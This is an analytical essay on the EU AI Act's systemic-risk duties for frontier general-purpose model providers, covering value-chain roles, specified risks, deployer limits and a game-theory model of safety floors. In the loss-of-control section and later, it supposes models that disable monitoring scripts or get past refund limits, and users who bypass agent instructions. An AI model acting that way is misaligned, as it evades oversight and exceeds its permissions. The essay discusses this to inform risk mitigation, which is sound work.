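# Mitigating systemic risk from frontier general-purpose AI models along the value chain

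## What is the AI value chain, and what is a systemic risk in it?

The AI value chain is the sequence of actors from those who train an AI model, through those who modify it, host it or build it into products, to those who use the products. A few companies train the most capable general-purpose models, which can write prose and software and handle many other tasks. Thousands of other firms build on those models. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates both groups, but only developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the dangers that stem from what such a model can do and that can spread into many products. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose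 AI models*. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

EU legislators gave model developers "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain". According to the European Commission's *Recital 101* page, they did so because one model may form the basis of many other companies' systems, and those companies need to understand the model to use it well and meet their own legal obligations. This is a reason for developers to share information, but the duty to reduce systemic risk needs a further argument, based on what these risks are and how they spread along the chain.

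### From the developer to the bank's customer

A hypothetical AI value chain has four businesses. A developer trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others. A firm that specialises in financial language fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains the model further on a smaller set of its own examples, here banking conversations. A software company builds the fine-tuned model into a customer-service agent, a program that answers questions and can take actions such as blocking a lost card. A bank buys the agent and puts it on its website.

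The developer is the *provider* of the model. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. The fine-tuning firm is a *downstream modifier*, and it takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model substantially. The software company is a *downstream provider* because it supplies a system that contains a model. The bank, which uses that system under its own authority, is the *deployer*. Its customers are not deployers, since the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. One company can hold several roles, as when a developer that runs its own chatbot provides both the model and the system.

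A model computes an output from an input. The software company turns it into a system by adding a chat window, customer records and permission to block cards. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) describes a model on its own as inherently incomplete, since it can perform no task until someone builds it into a system. Training a model to refuse certain requests is a safeguard in the model, while a filter on its answers or a rule that a human must approve each payment is a safeguard in the system.

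The Act's rules on systemic risk apply to models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (July 2025, "the Code" from here on), is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet those rules. The Code also covers only models, but companies that sign it accept that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, because both affect what the model does and how well its safeguards work.

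How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how the model reaches the next firm in the chain. In practice, a model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the routes to market, including a public download, a copy on a customer's own machines, a cloud service and a programming interface (API), through which another company's software sends requests and receives answers. A developer that uses any of these routes places the model on the market and becomes its provider.

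With *hosted access*, the weights stay on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls. The agent sends each bank customer's question to those computers, so the provider can filter it, log it or cut off the account behind it. With *open weights*, anyone can download, run and alter the model. The bank could then run the agent in its own data centre, and the developer might never know that the bank is using the model. An intermediate option is for the provider to give a business customer a private copy to run on its own machines. The provider then knows who has the weights but may see none of the traffic.

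### The definition in Article 3(65)

Economists use "systemic risk" for the danger that a whole financial system breaks down, as when one bank's failure causes others to fail. The AI Act instead defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the value chain. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides this definition into three elements, as do the drafters of the Code.

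*Specific to high-impact capabilities.* High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. What "specific" adds is less clear, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

- The word could apply to a category of risk, such as help with cyber-attacks. Hardly anything would then qualify, because older models give some help too.
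- It could apply to the level of risk. A risk would then qualify if the most advanced models make harm significantly more probable or more severe than weaker models do.
- It could cover any capability that advanced models have, even one they share with weaker models, such as writing text. Large-scale discrimination and the confident production of false information would then come in.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the one about levels fits the law best, partly because the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Oddly, on that reading, a danger that old and new models pose equally is not systemic, however grave.

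A risk can meet the test of significant impact on the Union market through the reach of the models, or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The reference to the market is awkward, since discrimination or political disinformation can do serious damage without measurably affecting trade. Hacker and colleagues argue for reading "market" as a legal order that includes fundamental rights. The wording gives them some support, because it lists harm to fundamental rights among the causes of market impact, but they concede that this does not settle the matter.

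*Propagation at scale across the value chain.* Hacker and colleagues compare the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Digital Services Act concerns risks that spread from user to user, while the AI Act concerns risks that spread downstream, from a model into the services and applications that other companies build with it. A flaw in the developer's model can pass into the fine-tuned version, the agent and the bank's website, and at the same time into every other product built on that model.

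### Which models fall under the duty

Nobody can predict a model's future harms from its weights, so the legislators chose a measure that companies can calculate, the amount of computation used in training. It is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. If training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission uses a hundredth of that, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The total is typically proportional to the number of the model's parameters (mostly its weights) multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling both requires about four times the computation. Carey put the number of models above the 10^25 threshold at around twenty-five in 2025, all of them from private companies.

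Providers allocate computing power before a large training run starts, so they can work out in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. A provider may argue that its model is an exception and is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this, and its obligations continue in the meantime.

Under the Commission's guidelines, good safeguards do not exempt a model from being classified as posing systemic risk, but the provider may count them towards its duty to reduce that risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that advanced capabilities alone should not be enough for the classification, since a model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. The Commission has the better practical case, because otherwise a model could escape supervision on the basis of the safeguards that supervisors need to check.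 However, its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. The criteria include the size of the model and its training data, its types of input and output, and its number of business users. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Carey and Hacker and colleagues both object that computation is a poor measure of danger, and that a smaller model deep inside critical infrastructure may matter more than a huge one that few people use. The power to designate partly addresses this objection. It requires "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a smaller model could qualify because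 of its impact.

### Four risks that providers must always examine

Companies that sign the Code search for five broad types of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must also examine four specified risks, whatever they find. Samwald and colleagues trace these risks to a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its circumstances, such as its access to tools or the number of its users. Capabilities and propensities come with the model's weights, but circumstances differ from product to product, and a firm further down the chain often sets them. Four hypothetical cases illustrate this.

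*Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm* covers attacks and accidents that a model helps cause, for instance by making it much easier for an unskilled person to obtain a weapon. Suppose a model can explain why an attempt to grow a dangerous pathogen failed. A biology tutor, a laboratory assistant and the bank's agent may all run on that model. The bank's agent has instructions to discuss only banking, but a user who gets past them can get the same explanation.

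*Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The property that spreads in this case may be a tendency, such as working around restrictions to finish a task. In a programming tool, a model with that tendency might switch off a monitoring script that slows it down. In the bank's agent, it might look for a way past the refund limit.

*Cyber offence* means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model that finds security flaws in software is useful to a company that sells code review. A general office assistant built on the same model has the same skill, and an attacker who rents access to either product can try to use that skill against someone else's network.

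*Harmful manipulation* is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. If a model becomes unusually persuasive over a long conversation, companion apps, campaign tools and sales assistants built on it may become so too, even if their makers did not intend it.

By contrast, an employer might train a hiring tool on its own past decisions, which favoured men, and the tool might go on favouring them. This could harm thousands of applicants, but the bias comes from that employer's records and has to be fixed in that tool. Changing a general-purpose model further up the chain would not remove it. The AI Act deals with such cases by regulating how AI is used. Employment is on its list of high-risk areas, and the National Law Review reports that the obligations for stand-alone systems in those areas now start on 2 December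 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the similar example of tools that score applications for public permits, and acknowledges that deployers' actions can cause bias.

Bias can also affect several uses at once. Hacker and colleagues describe a leading language model whose skewed outputs spread into hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. The harm is still bias, as in the employer's case, but it now comes from the shared model, so an employer that corrects its own tool does not fix the others.

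### Objections to the definition

Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive. They are the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target. A model could stop counting as a source of systemic risk because a competitor had released a stronger one, even though its own users and dangers had not changed. The European Commission agrees that the standard is not a fixed level of capability. The compute threshold slows the movement, because a model above it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities until the Commission accepts an argument to the contrary.

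"Recursive" is perhaps a little harsh, since one can compare a model with its rivals on tests. But a model's rank doesn't show how dangerous it is. Hacker and colleagues point to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. EU legislators have since used the 2026 regulation, rather than the systemic-risk rules, to ban AI systems that generate such images. The ban was sensible, but it also supports the critics' point that widespread harm does not require the most advanced model.

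The Code answers part of this. Its three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk repeat the legal definition and clear up nothing. The drafters added six "contributing characteristics", however, that describe the risk itself:

- it grows with a model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier of them;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than people can respond;
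- it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- its effects are hard or impossible to reverse;
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage.

A provider can apply most of these without knowing where its model ranks. Help with a biological weapon clearly has several of them, while giving the wrong opening hours has hardly any. But Samwald and colleagues give no weights or thresholds for the list, so two careful companies could still disagree about a case in the middle. This matters less for the four specified risks, because signatories must examine them anyway.

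It matters more for discrimination. Fundamental rights are among the five broad types, and non-discrimination is one of the examples signatories must draw on, but neither is among the four specified risks. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will give such risks much attention in practice. Carey expects the companies, which have the technical expertise, to favour risks they can measure.

He also sees a gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems. A product may carry the systemic risk of the model inside it and still face little more than transparency rules, unless its use is on the high-risk list. The bank's agent would probably be such a product as long as it only answers questions and blocks cards, but an agent that assessed customers' credit would be on the list. Carey does not think the gap is easy to close. Heavier duties on the firms that build such products could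 help contain the risk, but they might also overburden small companies and split the work of managing it among many parties.

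## Which risks can deployers not address, and why?

A bank that buys a customer-service agent can do a lot to make it safe by deciding which accounts the agent can reach, who checks its answers and when to switch it off. The case for a separate duty on the model's provider depends on the risks that remain after this. There are five reasons why the bank may be unable to address some risks. It may not know about the danger, it may be unable to change the model, and it may lose little if strangers are harmed. The harm may also not involve its product at all, or the fault may be in a model that thousands of other products share. Most of this also applies to the software company that built the agent, though it has more technical skill and more say over the design.

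### What deployers know

The bank has not seen the training data and cannot easily find out what the model can do outside banking. To test whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen, the bank would need biologists and a set of sensitive test questions, and it has no business reason to run such a test. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues that developers should do this testing because they have the research staff and computing power, while deployers mostly treat the model as a given component.

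Providers could close part of this gap by telling customers what they found. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, but the drop is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and some of the others were stricter.

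By topic, companies averaged 75% on protections for use further down the chain, such as guidance on responsible use, but 32% on risks and 15% on the properties of their training data. Four of the 13 published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. A firm that builds on one of these models will therefore usually find instructions for using it safely, but little to help it judge whether those instructions are good enough.

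The index covers only public information, and a large bank may get more information under its contract. The AI Act now requires providers to give documentation to firms that build on their models. But Wan and colleagues collected the company reports in May and June 2025, shortly before that rule took effect. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may mean that business customers get answers when they ask.

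Firms that reuse open models have a different problem, which is that information about the models is often misplaced or incomplete. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and 95 who reuse models in software on GitHub. The reusers cared most about lists of a model's dependencies and about model cards, which are short documents on a model's uses and limits. The publishers preferred tools that make releases easier. The information often existed but was in the wrong place. Fewer than 32% of respondents traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories of Hugging Face models and found gaps in their information on limitations, safety risks and intended use.

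Even full documentation might not include the banking-specific information a bank needs. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 papers, found that firms increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but few of these fit the application or field. Providers also lack information. IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues that they do not know how much their business customers use the models, or for what.

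Deployers' ignorance is an obstacle, but better disclosure could partly remove it, so it supports a duty to inform more than a duty to mitigate. If the bank learned that its model could help with a pathogen, it could filter its own chat window or choose another model, but anyone who wanted that help could still try a different product.

### What deployers can change

*Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, divides the available methods into filtering the training data, training the model to refuse or "unlearn" something, and putting controls such as input and output filters around the finished model. The first two require access to the data or the weights, so the provider largely controls them when deployers have only hosted access. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but within limits the provider sets. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On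 Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, add that a firm with such partial access may weaken a safeguard without noticing and then lack the means to repair it.

Filters are often enough for a narrow product. A bank, for example, can block every question that isn't about banking, which the model's provider could never do for all its customers. A filter is less useful against an agent's tendency to work around restrictions, because each step the agent takes may look harmless. In that case, the bank would want a different model, or at least a retrained one.

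A deployer can change a model if its weights are open. A bank that uses such a model on its help page, for example, could retrain its copy, given the skill and the money. But this would do little to stop people from using the model to build a weapon, because the bank cannot change anyone else's copy and few such people would use the bank's.

### Who bears the harm

Suppose a user gets around the instructions a bank has given its AI agent and has the agent help attack a hospital's network. The attack harms the hospital and its patients, but the bank would have had to pay for the safeguard that could have prevented it. A deployer in this position tends to spend too little on safety. It has much stronger reasons to prevent the agent from giving its own customers wrong information or paying out refunds by mistake.

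Teichmann fears that if only providers had legal duties, deployers might use AI recklessly, reasoning that the provider had certified it. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that it happens. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a firm causing concrete harm by modifying a model, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. If so, firms would also be less afraid of being held liable.

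Incentives are the weakest of the five reasons for singling out providers, because providers would not suffer all the harm from a biological attack or a hospital outage either. Somebody therefore needs a legal duty, but incentives alone do not establish who, and formal models of them give different answers depending on what each party can do.

### Harm that bypasses the deployer

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without using the bank's agent. A developer also uses its own models, often before anyone else has access to them, and can cause harm while testing them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide to testing frontier models from the think tank CSIS, mentions "recent failures of containment", and some of the incidents of 2026 were of this kind. Even the best-informed and most conscientious deployer could have done nothing about them, which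 is the clearest reason for a duty on providers.

Outsiders can check only part of what providers do to protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies disclosed their protections. They also cite an earlier count, in which 11 of the 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about those commitments by the end of 2024. The two counts cover different companies, so comparing them does not show how much practice has improved.

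Misuse by another customer is a less clear-cut case. If that customer buys directly from the provider, no deployer stands between them. If it uses another firm's product, that firm could in principle stop the misuse, so a duty on all deployers would cover the case. But an attacker can look for a deployer that fails to block the request. Williams and colleagues report that a Microsoft service offering OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. If 99% of 18,000 firms blocked a dangerous request, 180 would still let it through. A provider that hosts the model can apply one check to requests from all of these firms.

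### One model in many products

A single firm cannot see from its own records that a fault in a shared model would make many firms fail at once. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If their models are unrelated, about ten firms fail each day, and their customers can go to the others. If they all use the same model and the fault is in that model, all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, and each firm sees the same 1% failure rate, but in the second case its customers have nowhere else to go.

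The bank can sensibly keep a second model in reserve, but two models with different names may derive from the same earlier model and share its faults. Most people in the Hugging Face survey did not check that far back. A second model also protects only the bank. The provider can more easily find a shared fault, since reports from many customers can show a pattern, and it can repair a hosted model for all of them at once.

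A flaw in a shared safeguard can affect every product that relies on it. If 1,000 products rely on the same training to refuse dangerous requests, wording that defeats it in one product will probably work in many others. The provider has saved those firms from building their own safeguards, but it has also removed the variety that might have contained the failure. A permission that a bank sets itself, such as allowing its AI agent to block cards but not to move money, still holds when the refusal training fails.

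Updates carry a similar risk, because a change that fixes one product may break another. Wan and colleagues found that six companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, published no protocol for numbering and retiring versions of their models. Firms that build on those models may find it hard to tell what has changed, or whether they are using the right version.

### Dividing the work

Researchers had trouble assigning responsibility along the chain well before the Act was final. The European Commission's draft of 2021 did not mention general-purpose models and mostly assumed one provider and its users. In 2022 the think tank CEPS published a study by Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, which described seven arrangements:

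1. A company builds a system for its own use.
2. A contractor builds one for a client.
3. A company sells access through an application or an API.
4. A vendor sells software that trains a model on the buyer's data.
5. A vendor sells a system that goes on learning from its users.
6. One developer trains a model and another fine-tunes it.
7. A developer combines several models in one product.

Engler and Renda found that in several of these, neither party could fully evaluate and alter the system. Their example for the fourth is software that American colleges use to set tuition prices. The vendor controls the code but never sees a college's data, while the college has little access to the code. They wanted the Act to discourage firms from building high-risk systems on general-purpose models reached through an API, because those firms would be selling something they could not fully observe,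 let alone control. The legislators instead gave model providers duties of their own.

Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing such duties. Responsibility should go to those who control the relevant part of the system, can foresee the harm, benefit from the system, and are able to act. For an accurate high-risk product, this means the provider trains a sound model and discloses its known limits, the firm that builds the product tests it for its purpose, and the deployer monitors how it performs.

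The principles sometimes conflict. Benefit is little help in assigning responsibility, since everyone in the chain benefits. For open-weight models, Teichmann gives priority to control and shifts much of the burden to whoever deploys the model, because the developer can no longer control its use. This seems hasty, because the developer has complete control until release and is probably the only party that can test for the most dangerous capabilities.

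Foreseeability, capability and control are the most useful of the four for sorting actual risks. The table applies them to eight.

| Risk | Who can foresee it | Who can act on it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | The provider, with specialist testers | Mainly the provider | Remove the capability, train the model to refuse, or restrict access |
| Theft of the weights | The provider | The provider, and any firm that holds a copy | Secure the computers and limit who can copy the weights |
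| A tendency to evade restrictions | The provider in tests, the deployer in daily use | Both | Retrain the model; limit what it can reach and keep a way to stop it |
| A fault in a shared model | The provider, especially if customers report problems | The provider | Correct the model and tell customers what changed |
| Phishing emails | Anyone in general, but hardly anyone from a single request | Email services, and providers that host models | Scan messages and block malicious links; suspend accounts |
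| Wrong medical advice | The hospital, with error rates from the provider | Mainly the hospital | Test the tool on its own patients' data and have doctors check the answers |
| Excessive tool permissions | The software company and the deployer | The same two | Remove permissions the task does not need; require human approval |
| Bias from an employer's own records | The employer | The employer and its software supplier | Compare outcomes between groups and correct the tool |

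The last three rows show risks that deployers can address. A hospital knows its patients and can foresee that busy doctors will trust a tool too much. It can train its doctors and decide when they must confirm a diagnosis. The model's developer cannot do this for every hospital. Whether an agent should be able to issue refunds without approval depends on the bank's procedures, and training the model perfectly would not settle the question.

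### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that safety work concentrates far too much on models. In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, which is mainly about misuse, they argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, the text of a phishing email may contain only a reminder that a deadline is close and a request to click on a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

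They make the same argument about disinformation. An adversary can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This may work even better than lying. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false posts did. They conclude that defences should mostly be placed where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious links to counter phishing.

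McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers working on frontier models more often study dangers that go beyond any one application.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, deployers may not be able to prevent misuse. An email service that scans for phishing may have no connection with the model that wrote the message. A bank that deploys a model knows its own context, but not the context in which another customer's emails will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggest that whoever hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than a single request does.

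Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This is surely right, but it leaves open which measures belong where.

A more specific reply is that some capabilities are dangerous in nearly every context. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this for sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used, and they want models to refuse requests for them. Detailed help with making a dangerous pathogen more infectious is a similar case. A few laboratories may have a legitimate need for it, but a tutoring app, a sales assistant and a bank have none. A provider can therefore refuse such requests by default without knowing much about the person asking.

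Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about biological weapons was already on the internet, that the hard part was the laboratory work, and that most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology. The last point still limits what refusals can do. But the argument as a whole is weaker now, because a model that can guide someone through the laboratory work does more than repeat what is online. Wan and colleagues note that by 2025 several companies had said they needed safeguards to bring biological risk down to an acceptable level before release. This is the companies' own judgement, but it runs against their commercial interest.

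CSIS's guide suggests deciding such cases by considering what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has, which bottleneck it removes, and whether the same capability also helps defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar comparison. A model that writes good phishing emails adds little, since criminals could already write them. But a model that gives expert help with a failed experiment may remove the one obstacle an unskilled attacker could not get past.

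Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that models lack context about their users therefore holds for phishing, most disinformation and students who cheat on their homework, but their critics are right about pathogens and models that evade restrictions. The argument has little force for models that evade restrictions because a model does not need information about a user's purpose to stop disabling the software that monitors it.

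The risk of cyber-attacks is harder to classify, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or fix it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes varying access by type of user and context, so that a verified security firm could get help that an anonymous user could not. This would not fully solve the problem, since verified users can lie or lose control of their accounts. But it is better than refusing everyone or no one, and a provider can apply it as long as it hosts the model.

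## Where along the chain should a safety duty fall?

If either a model's provider or the firm that deploys it could prevent a harm, the law has to decide which of them must act, or whether both must. Economists' standard first answer is to give the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. This works well when one party can deal with a risk alone, but less well when both must take care.

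### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should generally make the party that could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost, the *cheapest cost avoider*, pay for it. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Courts and regulators must identify that party, but they do not need to know the best precaution.

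Suppose that 1,000 products rely on a model's refusal training and that a certain prompt wording defeats it. If each firm wrote its own filter for €10,000, the total would be €10 million. If the provider could retrain the model for €1 million, the provider would be the cheapest cost avoider. If a bank's agent had too many permissions, the cheapest cost avoider would be the bank, because it can remove a permission in minutes, whereas the provider would have to study every customer's procedures.

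Many risks need care from both the provider and the deployer, as in the textbook case of a road accident that both the driver and the pedestrian could have helped to prevent. Suppose a bank's agent pays out €100,000 a year in mistaken refunds. Retraining the model costs €10,000 and prevents half of the losses. Limiting the agent's permissions also costs €10,000 and prevents half of whatever losses remain. Either measure alone reduces the total cost to €60,000, and the two together reduce it to €45,000. But if the provider had to pay for every mistaken refund, the bank would have no reason to limit the permissions, and the total would stay at €60,000. The law can require reasonable care from both, but someone then has to decide how much care is reasonable.

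Another difficulty is that each firm's safety effort can depend on what it expects the other to do. If the provider knows the law will force its customers to make the product safe, it may do less itself.

### A game between two firms

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. The provider brings the model to some level of safety, and the downstream firm can raise it further before it sells the product. If either firm pulls out, both get nothing. In the simplest version the firms invest only in safety, and their payoffs are:

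U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

- U_G is the provider's payoff and U_D the downstream firm's. Each is a share of the revenue minus the cost of the safety that the firm adds.
- β₀ is the safety of the model when it leaves the provider, and β₁ is the safety of the finished product. The downstream firm adds the difference, β₁ − β₀, which cannot be negative.
- r is the revenue that each unit of final safety brings in.
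- δ is the provider's share of that revenue, between 0 and 1.
- c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Because of the squares, adding twice as much safety costs four times as much.

If the split is fixed at equal shares (δ = 0.5), with r = 4 and c₀ = c₁ = 1, the payoffs are U_G = 2β₁ − β₀² and U_D = 2β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

Solving such a game starts with the last move. If the downstream firm adds an amount x, it earns 2x more and pays x². Its marginal revenue is 2 and its marginal cost is 2x, so it stops at x = 1. The provider can anticipate this, so it expects a final safety of β₀ + 1 and a payoff of 2(β₀ + 1) − β₀², which is highest at β₀ = 1. Each firm therefore adds 1, final safety is 2, and each earns 4 − 1 = 3. This agrees with the paper's general solution, in which the provider adds δr/2c₀ and the downstream firm adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁.

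Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety of at least 1.6, below the previous level of 2, and places this duty on the downstream firm alone. If the provider adds nothing, the downstream firm must add all 1.6 itself. It earns 3.2 and pays 1.6² = 2.56, which leaves it only 0.64, but that is still better than pulling out. The provider earns 3.2 at no cost, more than the 3 it had before. So it invests nothing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

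If the regulator adds a floor of 1 for the provider, this option disappears. The provider adds 1, the downstream firm again finds it worthwhile to add 1, and safety returns to 2. The table shows these cases and three others with the same numbers.

| Floors | Provider adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Provider earns | Downstream firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
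| 1.6 for the downstream firm | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1 for the provider, 1.6 for the downstream firm | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 for the downstream firm | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 1.5 for the provider | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 2 for the provider, 4 for the downstream firm | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A safety floor on the downstream firm backfires only between 1.5 and 2, where it lowers safety. Below 1.5, the provider earns more by investing as before, so nothing changes. Above 2, the floor raises safety, but the provider contributes just enough to keep the downstream firm from withdrawing and takes all the profit. A floor of 1.5 on the provider alone achieves the same safety as a floor of 2.5 on the downstream firm alone, but a different party bears the cost.

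Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form has some floor that backfires, as long as both firms get a share of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the provider's share is small. If the provider received a quarter of the revenue in the example, only floors between 1.75 and 2 would backfire.

Fixing the revenue split is a simplification, because in the full game the firms bargain over it after they learn the floors. In the paper's example with r = 1, unregulated safety is 0.5 and the downstream floor is 0.49. If the firms choose the split that maximises their joint payoff, safety still falls to 0.49. The provider takes about 88% of the revenue and still does half of the work.

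The last row of the table shows a more hopeful result, in which both firms earn more than they would without regulation and the product is twice as safe. The firms could not have achieved this with a promise alone, because once the provider had added 2, the downstream firm would have earned more by adding 1 than by adding the promised 2. The provider would foresee this and invest less. Floors on both firms make the promise binding, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

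### Safety and performance together

In the fuller version of the game, the firms also invest in performance, and both safety and performance bring in revenue. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 such games by computer, with different safety floors and revenue splits. Safety again fell when the floor was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the downstream firm. Some combinations of floors on both firms left both better off, and rules for only one firm could not match the best of these results.

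One of the paper's examples has a single provider and three downstream firms in different fields. A minimum safety standard for the downstream firms alone lowers safety in two of the three fields and lowers total safety. A standard for the provider alone raises safety slightly in all three. Standards for both keep that improvement and make the least safe product safer.

The results also depend on whether safety and performance conflict, as when a model that refuses too much becomes less useful. When the conflict is strong and only one firm has a floor, whether the provider or its downstream customer, that firm works on safety and leaves performance to the other. When safety and performance instead support each other and both firms have floors, both go beyond what the law requires.

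### What the game leaves out

The game models incentives without data on real firms, and several of its assumptions matter a great deal for AI.

It treats safety as a single number, so a unit from the provider and a unit from the bank are interchangeable. In reality, a bank cannot do the provider's part for a hosted model. The example can reflect this if safety is made a hundred times more expensive for the downstream firm (c₁ = 100). Without regulation, final safety is then 1.01, nearly all of it from the provider. A downstream floor of 1.5 now raises safety to 1.5, because the provider has to supply most of it to keep the downstream firm from pulling out. So a duty on customers can put pressure on the provider when they cannot do the work themselves. But this works only if customers can tell how safe the model is and the provider cannot simply sell to someone else.

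The game also assumes perfect enforcement. Each firm either meets its floor or leaves the market, and inspection costs nothing. This assumption makes any rule for downstream firms look better than it would be in practice, because a regulator can monitor a dozen providers more easily than thousands of their customers.

In the one-attribute game, safety always earns revenue. That assumption is reasonable when safety means an agent that makes fewer mistakes, but a bank's customers will pay little or nothing extra for a model that cannot help to build a weapon. Where firms would invest nothing voluntarily, a weak floor has no voluntary effort to displace, so it is mainly likely to backfire for the kinds of safety that customers already value. The payoffs also leave out harm to strangers, which is the usual reason for imposing a safety duty.

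The game's most serious omission is malicious users. Every player in it would prefer a safer product if safety were free, and the downstream firm can only add to the provider's safety work. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals makes it less safe, and a legal floor will not stop someone who already intends to break the law. The case for acting upstream is stronger against such people because upstream safeguards do not depend on their cooperation. But those safeguards must survive attempts to remove them, and the game assumes they do.

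The argument is therefore most useful for ordinary products made by ordinary firms. In those cases, it is a good reason not to put the whole duty on those who build on a model, especially if the standard is low.

### Three options for modified models

Williams and colleagues consider the case that the game excludes, in which a downstream firm makes a model more dangerous. They count as downstream anyone who alters another company's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by building software around it that makes it more capable. In research they cite, most of the techniques studied for improving a trained model raised test results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They set out three options for lawmakers, which can be combined.

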